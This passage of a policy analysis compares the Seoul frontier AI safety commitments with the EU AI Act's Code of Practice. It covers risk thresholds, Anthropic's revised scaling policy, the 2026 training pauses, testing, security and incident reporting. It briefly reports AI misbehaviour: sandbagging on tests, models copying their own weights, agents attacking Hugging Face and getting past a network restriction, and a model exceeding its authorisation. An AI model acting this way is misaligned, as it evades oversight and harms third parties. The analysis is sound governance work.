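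- **Cyber offence.** A model might enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, by finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation.** A model might distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

For these four, a company must define capability tiers. For any other systemic risk it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

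The first draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among its main risks, but the final list does not include it. Signatories must still consider discrimination when they compile their own list of possible risks, along with privacy, public mental health, democratic processes and much else, though they may conclude that it is not a systemic risk of their model. Automated AI research is still covered, but as part of loss of control, which is defined to include models that create or improve other AI systems by themselves.

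The list also affects companies with older frameworks. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not for cyberattacks or manipulation. The company covers its legal duties in separate documents. It wrote one of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for a Californian law. According to Anthropic's summary, that framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control, but not harmful manipulation. Anthropic must also address manipulation to meet the Code.

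### A worked example

A hypothetical company has made the Seoul commitments and signed the Code, and it plans to release a model in the EU in three weeks. Its framework sets a cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it completes half of 50 simulated attacks on well-defended networks without human help. The new model completes 21, or 42%.

#### Under the Seoul commitments

The company chose both the test and the 50% line. It should have asked trusted outsiders for their views, including its home government "as appropriate", but it did not need their consent. A score of 42% is below the line, so undertaking IV does not apply and the launch can go ahead. The company has been monitoring how close the model is to the line, as undertaking II requires.

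The company must have published its framework with an explanation of the threshold, and it must be open with the public about how it applies the framework, though it may withhold results that would help attackers. Nobody outside the company has to see the model's score before launch, and the commitments don't provide for anyone to check it afterwards.

#### Under the Code

The company must approve its framework at least two weeks before the release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. Before the release it also carries out a full risk assessment, which must cover cyber offence. It writes scenarios of how the model could contribute to a large attack, runs the tests, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and compares the result with its risk tiers.

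Here the safety margin becomes important. If each simulated attack is an independent trial, the standard error of the score is

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 50) ≈ 0.07

so the 95% range is roughly 28% to 56%. The model's true success rate could already be above the line. Skilled attackers might also get more out of the model than the testers did. Suppose the company has set a margin of ten percentage points, so that any score above 40% counts as reaching the tier. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", and another company might have chosen five points and launched.

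At 42%, the company must add the safeguards its framework prescribes for the tier. It adds filters that block requests for help with attacks and reserves the model's full cyber abilities for vetted security firms. When it repeats the assessment, testers who try to get around the filters complete only two of the 50 attacks. The company decides that the remaining risk is acceptable and releases the model.

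The company records that decision in a Model Report. In the report, it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders had any influence. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, such as someone publishing a reliable way around the filters. If one of those conditions arose, the company would have to reassess the model and update the report.

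The AI Office receives the Model Report by the day of the launch, or up to 15 business days later if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends a shorter interim report, with its reasons for proceeding, without delay. The Office therefore does not approve the launch, and it may first read those reasons when the model is already in use.

#### If the safeguards fall short

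Now suppose that better testing raises the model's unprotected score to 27 out of 50, or 54%, and that the filters barely reduce it. The model exceeds the threshold under both instruments, and neither allows a release. In the extreme case, Undertaking IV would require the company to abandon the model. Under Measure 4.2, the company withholds the model, improves the safeguards and reassesses the model for as long as the risks remain unacceptable.

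The example also shows an ambiguity in undertaking IV. Companies may proceed if "residual risks" (those left after safeguards) stay below the threshold. But filters do not change what the underlying model can do, so a model that crosses a capability threshold stays above it even with filters. The promise makes sense only if the company also decides how much risk it will accept from the model with its safeguards, and the Code requires it to explain that decision.

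A company under pressure could raise its threshold from 50% to 60%. Under the Seoul commitments, it would have to publish its reasons. A signatory of the Code would have to log the change, explain it and send the new framework to the AI Office within five business days. It would also have to show that the new criteria keep risks acceptable, and the Commission could decide that the criteria do not satisfy Article 55.

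### Who should draw the line

The main criticism of both instruments is that each company sets its own risk threshold. Two companies with equally dangerous models can reach opposite decisions and both keep their promises. The company that accepts more risk also gets to market first, which gives it a competitive advantage.

Defenders of the Code can reply that signatories have much less freedom than the Seoul companies, because they must use measurable tiers, cover the four named risks and give their reasons to a regulator. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The AI Office also receives frameworks from many companies, so it can notice when one sets a much higher limit than the others.

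This is a good reply to the charge that companies can do as they like, but the original problem remains, because a measurable tier need not be strict. A tier set at 90% of the simulated attacks would be as easy to measure as one set at 50%. The Code contains no common level for any of the four risks, so when the AI Office thinks a company's limit is too high, it has to argue from general terms such as "acceptable" and "state of the art".

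Aviation regulators, by contrast, set the risk threshold themselves. For large aircraft, the EU's aviation safety agency expects any failure that would cause a catastrophe to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers have to demonstrate this before the agency certifies a design, and they cannot justify a threshold of one in a million by pointing to a competitor that uses it.

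The figure comes from a simple calculation. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, which makes one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the total equally among them:

10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

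AI developers have no comparable accident records. Catastrophic harm from a model may never have happened, and past frequency is a poor guide to risk when new models can do things that old ones could not. Unlike mechanical wear, attackers also adapt to safeguards. No company could prove that it met a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours of use, however precise that limit sounds.

The comparison still weakens one argument for letting companies set their own limits, that regulators must wait until the science is ready. The assumption of a hundred failure modes was admittedly arbitrary, but it has worked well enough for decades. A regulator could set a common capability test and threshold for, say, help with biological weapons, and revise both as evidence came in. The first threshold would probably be somewhat wrong, but it would apply equally to every company.

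Measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold is the harder problem. Anthropic (2026) describes its own experience with this. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models appear by the time such studies finish. It called this situation a "zone of ambiguity". The meaning of a threshold can also be unclear. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to compressing two years of AI progress into one, and in April 2026 the company had to explain that "progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers.

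### The shared thresholds that governments planned

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed in Seoul for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the sixteen companies would also work with governments and others to define thresholds before the Paris summit.

The governments had promised less than that. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers said they planned to identify thresholds with companies, civil society and academics, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They did not commit to adopting any proposals or to making companies follow them.

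The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, did some preparatory work, surveying experts on thresholds and publishing its findings around the time of the Paris summit. But the summit's declaration of February 2025 set no thresholds. The United States declined to sign it, as did the United Kingdom, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit. Governments do not seem to have agreed on common thresholds since.

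Under Undertaking II of the pledge, companies should align their thresholds with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. The treaties against chemical and biological weapons prohibit the weapons themselves but do not specify how much help from an AI model is too much. Without the planned thresholds, the companies had nothing more precise to align with.

The Code gave the EU, which had joined the Ministerial Statement, an opportunity to set the risk thresholds that the 27 countries had not set together. The drafters wrote a detailed procedure for using thresholds, but they too left companies to choose the levels.

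### Anthropic's policy of February 2026

Anthropic helped to invent the promise to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original explanation that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. The contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* show that version 2.2, the last before the change, still had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling".

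Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Strong assurances against catastrophe at each level of capability are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations:

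- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

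The policy contains no promise to delay in the important intermediate case, where a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic would have to publish an analysis of the risks and compare itself with its competitors. If its case for going ahead depended heavily on that comparison, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, would have to approve the analysis.

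| Text | What triggers a stop | Effect of a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original policy, 2023 | Capabilities outrun the required safeguards | None stated in the pause commitment |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Inadequate safeguards, while Anthropic leads or all rivals are careful | Can release Anthropic from its promise to delay |
| Seoul undertaking IV | Safeguards cannot keep risks below the company's thresholds | None |
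| Measure 4.2 of the Code | The company does not find the model's systemic risks acceptable | None |

Anthropic's main reason was that the overall danger depends on all developers. If careful companies paused while careless ones continued, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. It said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Its more practical reasons were that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, the political climate had become hostile to regulation, and a company could hardly meet some of the highest requirements alone, such as protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic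 executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This argument has some merit, because a pause by one company removes only one source of risk and may do little for the world if its rivals carry on. But every company in the race can use the same argument to continue. A promise to stop is supposed to help when stopping would hurt the company, and the new policy releases Anthropic from that promise in the case where stopping would hurt it most.

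The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises from AI companies worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who accepted significant responsibility for the change, argued that the company could always revise the policy and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also conceded that people could easily have thought otherwise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

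#### What the change means for Seoul and the Code

Undertaking IV has no exception for careless competitors. If Anthropic went ahead with a model above its own threshold because a rival was about to do the same, the decision would be hard to reconcile with its Seoul promise. Whether the change of policy already conflicts with that promise depends on how broadly one reads the clause that lets companies' approaches evolve. On the broader reading, Anthropic complied by publishing the change and its reasons. Its announcement does not mention the Seoul commitments.

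Measure 4.2 still applies to Anthropic after the change, because the company has signed the whole Code. Its new policy promises to address legal requirements that go further than the policy in separate documents. Anthropic therefore has two sets of rules for the same decision, and the stricter set is written partly for a regulator.

Measure 4.1 lets signatories propose their own criteria for "acceptable" risk and does not expressly forbid comparisons with rivals' models. But it refers to the risks "stemming from the model", which makes it hard to argue that a dangerous model is acceptable because others are equally dangerous. The Code allows some comparisons, within limits. A signatory may do less work on a model that is as safe as an older one, but only if it knows the older model well and has no reason to think that model's risks unacceptable. A model weaker than one that anybody can download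 is exempt from the rules on securing weights. Neither rule lets a signatory release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, and the AI Office would have good grounds to object if one tried.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, of April 2026, made it explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has the appendix on competitors.

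### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, several companies did stop. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had also paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

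OpenAI then confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level, but still began a limited release two days later. Only a small group of testers got its full cyber abilities. This resembles the worked example, in which a model crosses a threshold and the company releases it with safeguards it considers sufficient.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent in it got past a network restriction, and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its "most capable models", the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On 28 September,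 Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's decisions to hold back training and a product until it had better safeguards closely resemble what undertaking IV and Measure 4.2 require. But neither OpenAI nor the news reports appear to have linked any of the pauses, or the shelved release, to the Seoul commitments or EU law. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August, sixteen days before OpenAI announced the training pause. That could have influenced the company, but so could embarrassment over the attack, possible lawsuits, pressure in Washington or its own framework.

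Other companies' behaviour also suggests that a binding promise was not necessary. Half a year after dropping its general commitment to pause, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta, which never signed the Code, delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to Mark Zuckerberg in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

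Most of these stops lasted weeks and followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies or worried their staff, so they are weaker evidence of what a company would do if a long delay meant losing its lead to a rival. The closest case is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The company gave up a planned release in a fast-moving market, though it already had a strong model on sale.

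For OpenAI's models that fall under the Act, the AI Office may know more than the public. Under the Code, serious incidents and near misses are reasons to reassess a model and update its Model Report, including the argument that its risks are acceptable. The company must send the AI Office that update with no redactions except those required by national security law. It only has to publish a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

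## Testing, security, responsibility and disclosure

A company tests its model to learn whether it has crossed a threshold, and outsiders can judge the company's conclusion only if they see the tests. The Seoul companies addressed these matters in undertakings I, VI, VII and VIII and in their list of best practices. The table shows their wording, taken from AGORA's archived text, alongside the EU rules.

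| Seoul commitments | AI Act | Code of Practice | What the EU rules add |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", with outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Article 55(1)(a) and (b) | Commitment 3, Appendix 3 | Standards for tests, and outside evaluators by default |
| Best practices: "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" | Article 55(1)(d) | Commitment 6, Appendix 4 | A named type of attacker and a list of defences |
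| VI: assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" | No express duty | Commitment 8 | Four separate roles |
| VII: "public transparency", with more detail for "trusted actors" | Articles 53 and 55(1)(c) | Commitments 7, 9 and 10 | Full reports to the AI Office, including on incidents |
| VIII: explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part | No express duty | Measures 1.1 and 7.2 | An account for the AI Office, on a narrower subject |

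A company that has not signed the Code has only the duties in the second column, but it must still show the Commission how it meets them.

### Testing a model

Undertaking I sets no standard for the quality of a test. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and the Code explains what that involves. Under Appendix 3, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces:

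- test results must be accurate, hold outside the test setting and come out the same when someone repeats the test;
- testers must bring out the model's full abilities, with at least the skill of the people who might misuse it;
- they must guard against sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose because it has recognised the test;
- they need relevant expertise, computing power, engineering support and enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days.

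The rule on full abilities can greatly change a test result. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 50 hacking tasks and completes 12 of the other 20. A careless tester would count the refusals as failures and record a score of 24%. But if the refused tasks are no harder than the rest, an attacker who gets past the refusals could expect to complete 60% of all 50 tasks. The Code tells companies to look for refusals and software bugs that make a model seem weaker than it is.

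Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, in which people explore a model for behaviour that nobody thought to put in a fixed test. After release, under Measure 3.5, the company keeps gathering evidence from sources such as user feedback, public forums and known malware. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office explained at the Taskforce's 17 July 2026 meeting how records of real use can complement pre-release tests. Some clauses let companies advance because a rival may deploy an unsafe system, and the Office said at the meeting that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

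Martino Lena (2026) argued in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that a company takes a position when it decides what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires it to disclose those choices as decisions. She proposed a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing how companies make them.

Her criticism is a little too broad for companies that signed the Code. Under Measure 10.1, they must record the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and give that record to the AI Office on request. But the Office has to know what to ask for, and the public does not see what it receives.

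### Outside evaluators

Undertaking I calls for outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so a company may conclude that it needs none. The Act leaves providers a similar choice, because recital 114 mentions both internal and independent external testing.

The Code's first draft went further, calling for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office and others, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, which noted that the Act did not provide for such audits. Industry respondents argued that qualified evaluators were scarce, that the science was young and that the Code should encourage outside tests without requiring them.

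The drafters kept the requirement but no longer named the AI Office as a tester. Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent evaluators must test a model for each systemic risk in addition to the company's own staff, with two exceptions:

- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code;
- the company has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and has still failed to appoint anyone qualified.

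Critics can fairly say that a company could use the two exceptions to avoid outside tests, since it decides for itself whether they apply. It also writes the call for evaluators and judges the replies, so it could offer unattractive terms and then report that no suitable evaluator had accepted.

However, the exception for similarly safe models applies only if the new model scores no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. A company could use the exception for a cheaper version of an existing model, but would struggle to justify using it for a model it advertises as its most capable yet.

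A company that searches for external evaluators and finds none must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it must justify the absence of evaluators in its Model Report. The AI Office can then compare that explanation with whether other companies found evaluators. The AI Office has also begun to work on who qualifies as an evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a report on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

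Late compliance is difficult because a public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks. The hypothetical company described earlier, which was three weeks from launch, would have had to start long before it knew the model's score.

#### What evaluators may see

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but it does not prohibit the company from paying for the work. A single fee presumably does not create dependence, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one company would be harder to call independent.

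Evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and other resources. Where appropriate, access includes the model's raw outputs, its chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem) and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Without access to that version, evaluators might measure only how well the model refuses. The company must not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and results without permission.

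A separate rule, Measure 3.5, applies after release. Unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow basic rules, such as not misusing private data. It normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

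The closest Seoul commitment is to follow the best practice of rewarding outsiders who find and report flaws. This helps a researcher who has found a flaw, but it gives no right to access a model without its safeguards or to publish over a company's objections.

AI Frontiers counted outside evaluation among the Code's main advances because it addresses the old complaint that companies evaluate their own models. How well it works will depend on what companies count as adequate evaluation. The Commission asked about outside evaluations in its first formal requests for information in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

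### Protecting the model

The Seoul companies promised "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" in undertaking III and included investment in cybersecurity in their list of best practices. Neither promise specifies which attackers the defences must stop, so a company could keep both with defences that stop an amateur but not a professional gang.

Article 55 requires "adequate" protection of the model and its physical infrastructure. Under Measure 6.1 of the Code, a company must turn this into a Security Goal that states whom its defences should stop. The goal must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state.

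The Code describes the outside attackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. This description closely follows the third of five attacker categories in a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, on securing model weights.

Insiders include disgruntled employees, spies who have taken jobs at the company, and AI models, since a model might copy its own weights elsewhere.

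Appendix 4 then lists defences. Among other things, a company must:

- register every device and location that holds unreleased weights;
- encrypt the weights in transit and, as appropriate, in storage;
- authorise each person and program with access, and check the list at least every six months;
- check the background of staff who might gain access to the weights;
- run models in isolated environments, known as sandboxes;
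- have testers attack its defences, and reward outsiders who find flaws.

A company may replace many of these measures with others that achieve the same purpose, if it explains the change in its Model Report. It may also phase them in as the model becomes more capable. The duties end when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The Code requires companies to plan for "other expected threat actors", based on their models' current and expected capabilities, but it does not name hostile states as attackers that every company must plan for. The developer of a model with strong cyber abilities would find it hard to claim that no state would want it. But the AI Office would have to argue that states are expected threat actors, and Anthropic has already said that a company acting alone can hardly protect its weights against the most capable states.

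Commitment 6 is also mainly about preventing the theft of model weights. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a different danger. A good sandbox guards against both, but the duty to prevent harm to outsiders comes mostly from the rules on assessing and mitigating cyber risk and loss of control.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Undertaking VI lets each company decide who holds which role, so one executive could hold every role, including that of checking their own work.

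Articles 53 and 55 do not tell companies how to organise themselves either, although recital 114 gives accountability and governance processes as examples of risk management. Commitment 8 of the Code fills this gap with four roles:

- Oversight: a committee of the board, or an independent body, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- Ownership: the executives in charge of research or products manage the risks that their own work creates, and the response to serious incidents.
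- Support and monitoring: another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps them and checks what they do.
- Assurance: someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate, with outside help as appropriate.

Under the Code, a company with this structure is presumed to fulfil Measure 8.1. That presumption covers the measure, not the Act. A company may arrange the roles differently if the result suits its size and risks, and smaller companies have simpler options.

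The most useful detail is that the executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development. A head of product who wants to launch has a reason to discount a worrying test result. Under the Code, a colleague with no product to launch also reviews the result, and an auditor can tell the board if that colleague has stopped challenging the head of product.

Other industries have long divided risk management in a similar way. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied the idea to AI companies before the Code existed. In its scheme, operational managers own the risks in a "cascading responsibility structure", a phrase the Code also uses, and senior executives in charge of product development are ultimately responsible.

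The European Commission's October 2026 study of Commitment 8 focuses on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. The study relates the commitment to best practice in other safety-critical industries and draws on *effet utile*, the EU principle that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. Under that reading, a company could hardly satisfy Measure 8.1 by appointing a chief risk officer who has no power to obtain test results.

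Measure 8.2 also requires the board to oversee the resources for these roles, including people, money, access to information and computing power. Seoul's "sufficient resources" could cover all four, but naming computing power matters in an AI company, where safety staff may compete for chips with the teams training the next model.

A company can still fill all four roles internally, since outside assurance is required only where appropriate. Commitment 8 makes it harder for one executive to ignore a danger, but does little if the whole leadership agrees to ignore it.

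#### Whistleblowers

If that happens, an employee may be the only person able to warn a regulator. The Seoul commitments do not mention whistleblowers. An EU directive protects them, but Prović pointed out that it probably does not cover employees outside the EU, such as those in the United States, where many of the people who build the leading models work. She also noted that earlier drafts of the Code contained whistleblower provisions, while the final text only refers to the directive.

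CSET (2025) read the final text more generously, as committing companies not to retaliate against staff who take their concerns to the authorities. The wording falls between the two accounts. Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote "a healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of what indicates one, including the absence of retaliation. This example is not limited to staff in the EU, so the AI Office could ask about an engineer dismissed in San Francisco, but it gives the engineer no claim to compensation or reinstatement.

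When the Code came out, the experts who wrote its safety chapter acknowledged the weakness and recommended a reporting channel at the AI Office that would accept anonymous disclosures and give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels do. The Commission opened a channel for reports about the AI Act in November 2025. An American employee can use it, but protection from an American employer still depends mostly on American law. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, protects certain employees of large developers who report catastrophic dangers.

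### What the public sees and what the AI Office sees

Undertaking VII makes publication the default, with only sensitive details reserved for trusted actors. Under the EU rules, most of the information goes to the regulator.

| Information | To the AI Office | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text, within five business days of approval | Summary, "if and insofar as necessary" |
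| Model Report | Full text, normally by the day of release | Summary, on the same condition |
| Serious incidents | First report within two to fifteen days | No duty under the Code |
| Detailed test records and key decisions | On request | No duty under the Code |
| Summary of training content | Public, so available to the Office too | Always, under Article 53 |

The Model Report gives the company's reasons for going ahead and all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and it explains how the company ran and scored the tests. It compares the risks with and without safeguards and describes how the company intends the model to behave, including the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user writes anything. It also describes the Security Goal and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. For its most capable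 models, a company normally updates the report at least every six months.

The company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can look at the model's behaviour as well as its score. Five is not many. Suppose the model cheats in 5% of its runs. The chance that at least one of the five samples shows this is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

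The Office would miss the problem about three times in four. With 59 samples, it would have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. The Code therefore lets the Office demand a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and companies must include any individual runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

#### Summaries instead of full reports

The public gets much less information. CSET criticised the Code for requiring companies to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. The company initially decides whether a summary is necessary, and Measure 10.2 exempts similarly safe or safer models. Researchers who want to challenge a safety claim may therefore have neither the test results nor a right to obtain them.

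One reply is that publishing a full report could help attackers and competitors, while the AI Office can read nearly all of it in confidence. AI Frontiers added that even summaries would improve on practice in mid-2025, when several companies had published no safety framework and many accounts of new models left out the safety tests. Both replies have some force, but the need to hide ways around a filter doesn't justify withholding whether it worked, and outside readers could help a regulator with a small staff.

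The voluntary pledge is stricter than the Code on publication, though no regulator can enforce it. If a company that has made both promises decides that the Code does not require a public summary for a particular model, Undertaking VII still commits it to being publicly transparent about how it assessed that model, subject to the exceptions for danger and trade secrets.

### Washington or Brussels

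The trusted actors in undertaking VII include a company's home government. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, that is the United States, although Google DeepMind is based in London. A company may also count the European Commission as a trusted actor, but does not have to.

Under the Act, by contrast, every provider on the EU market answers to the AI Office, wherever it is based.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, worked out what a company might tell the public or its home government before a large training run. His list includes:

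- the dates of the run and the computing power it will use;
- the training data, for instance whether they contain biological sequences;
- the abilities the company expects, and whether they will approach a threshold;
- where the computers are and who owns them;
- security measures;
- who will test the model, and for how long.

Governments could check these items against each other. Imagine a company that reports a cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

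100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If the company also reported a training total of 5 × 10^25, about a sixth of that figure, officials would have reason to ask how the chips were used the rest of the time.

Belfield expected companies to object that such reports are a burden and reveal their plans to rivals. He replied that companies already have all the information, and that writing it down costs very little compared with a frontier training run. Where publication would be harmful, companies could give the public a short statement and the government the rest. For example, a company might say publicly that its security is adequate and tell only the government which RAND security level it has reached.

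This is a proposal for carrying out the pledge, which does not require it. The EU rules already give the Commission some of the same information. A provider must notify the Commission of a model that will cross the compute threshold, and a signatory of the Code must approve its safety framework within four weeks of that notice. But the Commission still receives most of the evidence about a particular model in the Model Report, around the time of release.

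The US government can also affect what the AI Office sees, because national security laws may require a company to redact its Model Report. If the government classified the results of a model test related to nuclear weapons, an American company might have to remove them from its report, and the AI Office would have to judge the risk without some of the most important evidence. This exception may be unavoidable, since a code of practice cannot release a company from secrecy laws, but it gives the company's home government an influence over EU oversight that is not mentioned in the Act.

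### Reporting serious incidents

The legal duty to report serious incidents has no counterpart in the Seoul undertakings. Measure 9.3 of the Code turns the words "without undue delay" in Article 55 into deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights;
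- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the resolution. The Code says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

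The attack on Hugging Face, which took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, shows how the deadlines would work. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. If the Code's timetable applied, a first report was due by 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended. A company that takes longer to notice what its agents have done therefore has a later reporting deadline.

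Commentators disagreed on whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that the Act covered this incident but might not cover future ones. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training company's blog, wrote that the Act may not have required OpenAI's report.

The texts allow both views because they don't make clear whether such an attack is a serious incident under the Act, or whether the reporting duty covers a model still in testing. A clear rule would be better than relying on companies to report when in doubt, especially since a company that reports early may face more questions than one that keeps quiet.

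### Where Seoul asks for more

Undertaking VIII covers outsiders' role in assessing the risks, judging the company's framework and checking whether the company follows it. The Code requires a narrower account, covering only their influence on the decision to go ahead with a model. This account goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

The Code recognises the importance of involving civil society and gives community consultations and talks with affected groups as examples of ways to gather evidence, but a company may choose other methods. Undertaking VIII does not oblige companies to consult the public either, because of the words "if at all". A company that does not consult the public could keep its promise by saying so.

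Another part of the Act covers the best practice on AI-generated sound and images, so the Safety and Security chapter has no counterpart to it. Since 2 August 2026, providers of generative AI systems have had to add machine-readable marks to their output, with a transition until 2 December for certain systems already on the market. Businesses that use AI professionally must label deepfakes, and sometimes also AI-written text on matters of public interest. Mondaq's *The EU's New AI Transparency Rules* notes that these duties have a separate voluntary code. Here the law goes further than the pledge, which concerned only sound and images.

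The Seoul promise to report publicly on a model's abilities and limits also goes further than Article 53, which requires providers to give similar information to businesses that build on the model, but not to the public.

The Code almost entirely omits the pledge to prioritize research on societal risks. Companies must consider risks to society when they assess a model, and the Code lists supporting academic study of that model as one example of how to monitor it after release. But a company could close a team that studies how AI affects employment or trust in the news and still follow every measure in the chapter.

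## Whether companies kept their Seoul pledges, and what the law changed

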